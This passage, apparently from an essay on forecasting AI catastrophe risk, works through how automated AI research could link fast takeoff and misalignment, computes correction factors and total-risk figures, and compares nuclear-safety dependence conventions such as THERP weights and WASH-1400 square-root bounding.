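| 50% | 35% | 35% | 12.25% | 16% | 1.31 |
| 90% | 55% | 47% | 25.9% | 27.2% | 1.05 |
| 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 1 |

The gap in percentage points is largest when D has a probability of 50%, but the factor is largest when it has a probability of about 20%. The factor divides the gap by the product of the separate probabilities, which is much smaller when D is unlikely. In general the peak comes at

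d = 1 / (1 + √(u·v)),

so the more D matters, the less likely it has to be for the factor to reach its maximum. With u at 6 and v at 2.5, the peak is at 20.5%.

As the probability of D rises from 50% to 90%, the correction nearly disappears, while the joint probability rises from 16% to 27.2%. The separate probabilities, 55% for a fast takeoff and 47% for misalignment, already reflect most of the effect of D, so multiplying them gives 25.9%, which is almost right. A correction factor near 1 can therefore mean either that D has little effect or that D is almost certain to happen, and the risk is very different in the two cases.

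This makes outdated estimates a bigger problem than dependence for anyone whose probability of automated research has risen quickly. Suppose a forecaster raises the probability of D from 50% to 90% but still uses the old figures of 35% each for takeoff and misalignment. Multiplying those figures gives a joint probability of 12.25%, when it should be 27.2%, or 2.2 times as high. With D at 90%, the correct dependence factor is only 1.05, so nearly all of the error comes from the old separate probabilities. Multiplying the old product by 1.31 would raise it only to about 16%.

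However, near-certainty about automation doesn't determine how fast AI will progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two limits on how quickly research capacity can grow as AI improves. One is the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The other is how quickly AI reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do, since those tasks hold back the rest. In the long run, the slower of the two determines how fast research capacity grows, and that growth then has to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

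The model summarises this race in a number called the binding returns, which must be above 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration to occur. Each additional 1% of cumulative research raises the technology's growth rate by 0.3% if the binding returns are 1.3, but lowers it by 0.2% if they are 0.8. Automating more research tasks can't produce an explosion if gains in effective compute are too small, nor can efficient algorithms if some human tasks remain hard to automate.

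A simpler model from Chan and colleagues shows how much this could matter even after AI systems have taken over all the research. They write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the effective amount of research labour, λ is how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If every improvement simply makes the AI researchers cheaper to run, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r, the returns to research effort, is λ/β.

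Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use. If λ is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 15 months. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer, and the same improvement takes about seven and a half years. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how A should weigh cheaper AI against more capable AI, so a thousandfold improvement in A could mean quite different things.

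A forecaster who is certain that automated research will arrive can therefore use a different shared cause, which is whether its improvements compound strongly. Suppose they do in half of all futures, and that in those futures fast takeoff has a probability of 95% and misalignment 70%. In the other half, the probabilities are 25% and 30%. The separate probabilities are still 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%, but the joint probability is 37%, higher by a factor of 1.23.

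The factor would be smaller if misalignment came mostly from handing research and review to AI systems, because that handover happens whether or not the improvements compound. If a fast takeoff added only ten percentage points to the probability of misalignment, as in the earlier version of the illustration, the joint probability would be 32.4% and the factor 1.08. Uncertainty about compounding could produce a large correction only if strong compounding also made misalignment much more likely.

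Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loops are still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. Someone who agrees could be nearly certain about automated research and still put the probability of compounding close to 50%. Asking this person whether a doubling of the pace will lead to a tenfold acceleration could reveal more dependence than asking about D again.

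### The effect on total risk

Misaligned AI can be catastrophic even after a slower takeoff, so the joint probability of a fast takeoff and misalignment isn't the total probability of catastrophe. If the separate probabilities of a fast takeoff and of misalignment stay fixed, the correction raises the probability of misalignment with a fast takeoff and lowers the probability of misalignment with a slower one by the same amount.

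Suppose catastrophe occurs in 80% of futures with a fast takeoff and misaligned AI, in 30% of those with a slower takeoff and misaligned AI, and in no other futures. The figures in the running illustration are then as follows.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Share of futures if independent | Share with the shared driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, misaligned AI | 80% | 12.25% | 16% |
| Slower takeoff, misaligned AI | 30% | 22.75% | 19% |
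| Aligned AI | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| Total risk of catastrophe | | 16.6% | 18.5% |

Total risk rises by a factor of 1.11, while the joint probability of a fast takeoff and misalignment rises by a factor of 1.31. The calculation can also be written as

total risk = 0.3 × P(misalignment) + 0.5 × P(fast takeoff and misalignment).

The first term applies a 30% chance of catastrophe to every misaligned future, with or without a fast takeoff. The second adds 50 percentage points for those with a fast takeoff, and only this term depends on the link between the premises. The shared driver raises the joint probability by 3.75 points, so it raises the total probability of catastrophe by half that, about 1.9 points.

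With the same chances of catastrophe, the other cases change as follows.

| | Factor for the joint probability | Total risk if independent | Total risk with dependence | Factor for total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.05 | 15.75% | 16% | 1.02 |
| Running illustration | 1.31 | 16.6% | 18.5% | 1.11 |
| Strong | 2.32 | 14.0% | 20.3% | 1.45 |
| Complete overlap at 35% | 2.86 | 16.6% | 28% | 1.68 |

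The change in total risk depends on how much safer a slower takeoff is. If misaligned AI were harmless after a slower takeoff, total risk would change by the full factor of 1.31. If it were equally dangerous at either speed, the dependence would have no effect on the total. Someone who expects misaligned AI to take over whether takeoff is fast or slow can therefore accept the shared-cause argument without changing their total estimate.

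Other dangers of a fast takeoff, such as people using powerful aligned systems to seize control or start a war, can reduce the effect further. If catastrophe followed in 10% of futures with a fast takeoff and aligned AI, total risk would be 18.9% under independence and 20.4% with the shared driver, a factor of 1.08. The shared driver makes fast takeoffs coincide more often with misalignment and therefore less often with alignment, so some of the added risk replaces risk from misuse. If fast takeoff and misalignment each added a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, regardless of the other, the shared driver would leave total risk unchanged.

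The probability of automated research usually affects the total more than the correction does. With the original chances of 80% and 30%, raising that probability from 50% to 90% increases total risk by more than nine points, from 18.5% to 27.7%. Accounting for dependence adds 1.9 points at 50% and less than one point at 90%.

The joint probability is still the better figure for some purposes. A government deciding whether it needs an emergency plan that works within weeks should care how likely misalignment and a fast takeoff are to coincide, even if the total risk is the same. But a forecaster with a published figure for the total probability of AI catastrophe shouldn't multiply it by a factor that applies only to catastrophes involving both misalignment and a fast takeoff.

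### Dependence levels in nuclear safety

Nuclear safety analysts also have to combine failures whose dependence they can't measure, and they have conventions for choosing a number. A forecaster might be tempted to borrow one.

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sets out such a convention for mistakes by plant workers. Someone who makes a mistake in one task may be more likely to make another in the next, perhaps because the tasks are closely related. The handbook uses five levels for the strength of this link: zero, low, moderate, high and complete dependence.

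In Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, the equations for the five levels reduce to a weighted average. THERP is the name of the handbook's method. Applied to two premises, the rule is

P(B given A) = w + (1 − w) × P(B),

where w is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, about 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. At 35%, low dependence raises the probability of the second premise to 38.25%, moderate to about 44.3% and high to 67.5%. The correction factors are about 1.09, 1.27 and 1.93.

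When the two premises are equally likely, w equals the correlation coefficient, so the running illustration's correlation of 0.16 falls just above the handbook's moderate level. The correction factor for a given level, as for a given correlation coefficient, varies with the underlying probability. For a mistake with a probability of 0.1%, low dependence raises the conditional probability to about 5.1%, a factor of 51.

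The convention also assumes that the second failure's probability is what it would be without any influence from the first. Forecasters who instead enter its overall probability, averaged over all futures, can get impossible answers. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 50% probability and misalignment has a 20% probability overall. High dependence would give misalignment a 60% probability after a fast takeoff, making the joint probability 30%. That is impossible because the two together can't be more likely than misalignment overall. Herberger and Boring, at Idaho National Laboratory, likewise note that the handbook's complete dependence doesn't always match the strongest positive dependence that probability theory allows.

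Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the weights. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. To estimate new ones, Yang and Park studied errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they compared how often students failed the second action after failing the first with the rate expected if the two failures were independent.

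Their preliminary estimates of w ran from about 20% to 100%, above the handbook's low and moderate levels. At a probability of 35%, that range would give factors from about 1.37 to the ceiling of 2.86. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two double failures. For the 20% estimate, five students failed the first action, and one of them also failed the second. If one more of the five had failed the second, the estimate would have doubled.

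The estimates also depend on an assumed independent error rate of 0.1%, which Yang and Park took from another method because they couldn't observe independent errors. But the students failed the earlier actions in 6% to 33% of trials. If the independent rate for the second action in that pair had been 20%, the same results would have shown no dependence. Every listed pair also had at least one double failure, while a pair with none would have produced an estimate of zero. The experiment is useful for showing how to measure dependence, but it doesn't yet provide reliable weights even for reactor operators.

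### Square-root bounding

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, used a different convention for failures with a common cause. It calculated a low and a high estimate and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

With two premises at 35%, a forecaster could use independence (12.25%) as the low estimate and complete overlap (35%) as the high one. The geometric mean of the two is √(0.1225 × 0.35), or about 20.7%, which gives a correction factor of 1.69. A factor calculated this way is always the square root of the ceiling for two equally likely premises. It is higher here than the running illustration's 1.31 only because the forecaster chose different bounds.

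A review group that the NRC set up to assess the study criticized its method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The report worked through the study's estimate of the chance that three adjacent control rods would all fail. Each rod had a one in 10,000 chance of failing. The study's low estimate, one in a trillion, assumed that the failures were independent. Its high estimate, one in a million, assumed that whenever one rod failed, there was a 1% chance that all three would. The geometric mean of the two estimates was one in a billion.

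Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the low estimate was absurd, and saw no reason to believe that the high estimate was equally far from the truth in the opposite direction, or to average on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times the study's answer.

The same choice matters much less for the AI premises because their bounds are close together. The ordinary average of 12.25% and 35% is about 23.6%, which gives a factor of 1.93 instead of 1.69. This average matches the handbook's estimate for high dependence, which gives equal weight to independence and complete overlap.

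The choice of upper bound matters much more. The control-rod study used a 1% link between failures, chosen by judgment, instead of assuming complete overlap. If a forecaster similarly assumed that 1% of fast takeoffs guarantee misalignment and that its probability is 35% in the rest, square-root bounding would give a factor of only 1.01. The factor of 1.69 comes from the most extreme upper bound available, so WASH-1400 is not a precedent for it.

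The reviewers could check the control-rod analysis against later experience. An inspection of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found its emergency shutdown system inoperable. NRC staff combined this single case with 659 reactor-years of operation and estimated that such a system had about a six in 100,000 chance of being out of order when needed, four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* largely agreed with the review group but disagreed about shutdown failures and about whether WASH-1400's overall results were too low. It argued that the results were at most four times too low and more probably too high.

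Neither convention is evidence about how AI progress affects alignment. The weights of 5%, 14.3% and 50% began as assumptions about people carrying out tasks in a power plant, and the square root is a rule for averaging two bounds. Nuclear analysts can test these conventions by repeating a procedure on a simulator or counting faults across reactors, but there are no recorded AI takeoffs to count.

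Lewis and colleagues accepted that risk analysis needs subjective probabilities, and noted that experienced bettors can judge horses' chances very accurately. They worried more about events nobody has experienced, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. When data are scarce and the theory is very uncertain, they preferred bounds to a single number, as long as the bounds are narrow enough to be useful and the analyst carries them through the rest of the calculation. The correction factor can be bounded between 1 and 2 for someone who gives automated research a 50% chance, thinks it makes both premises more likely, and sees no other link between them.
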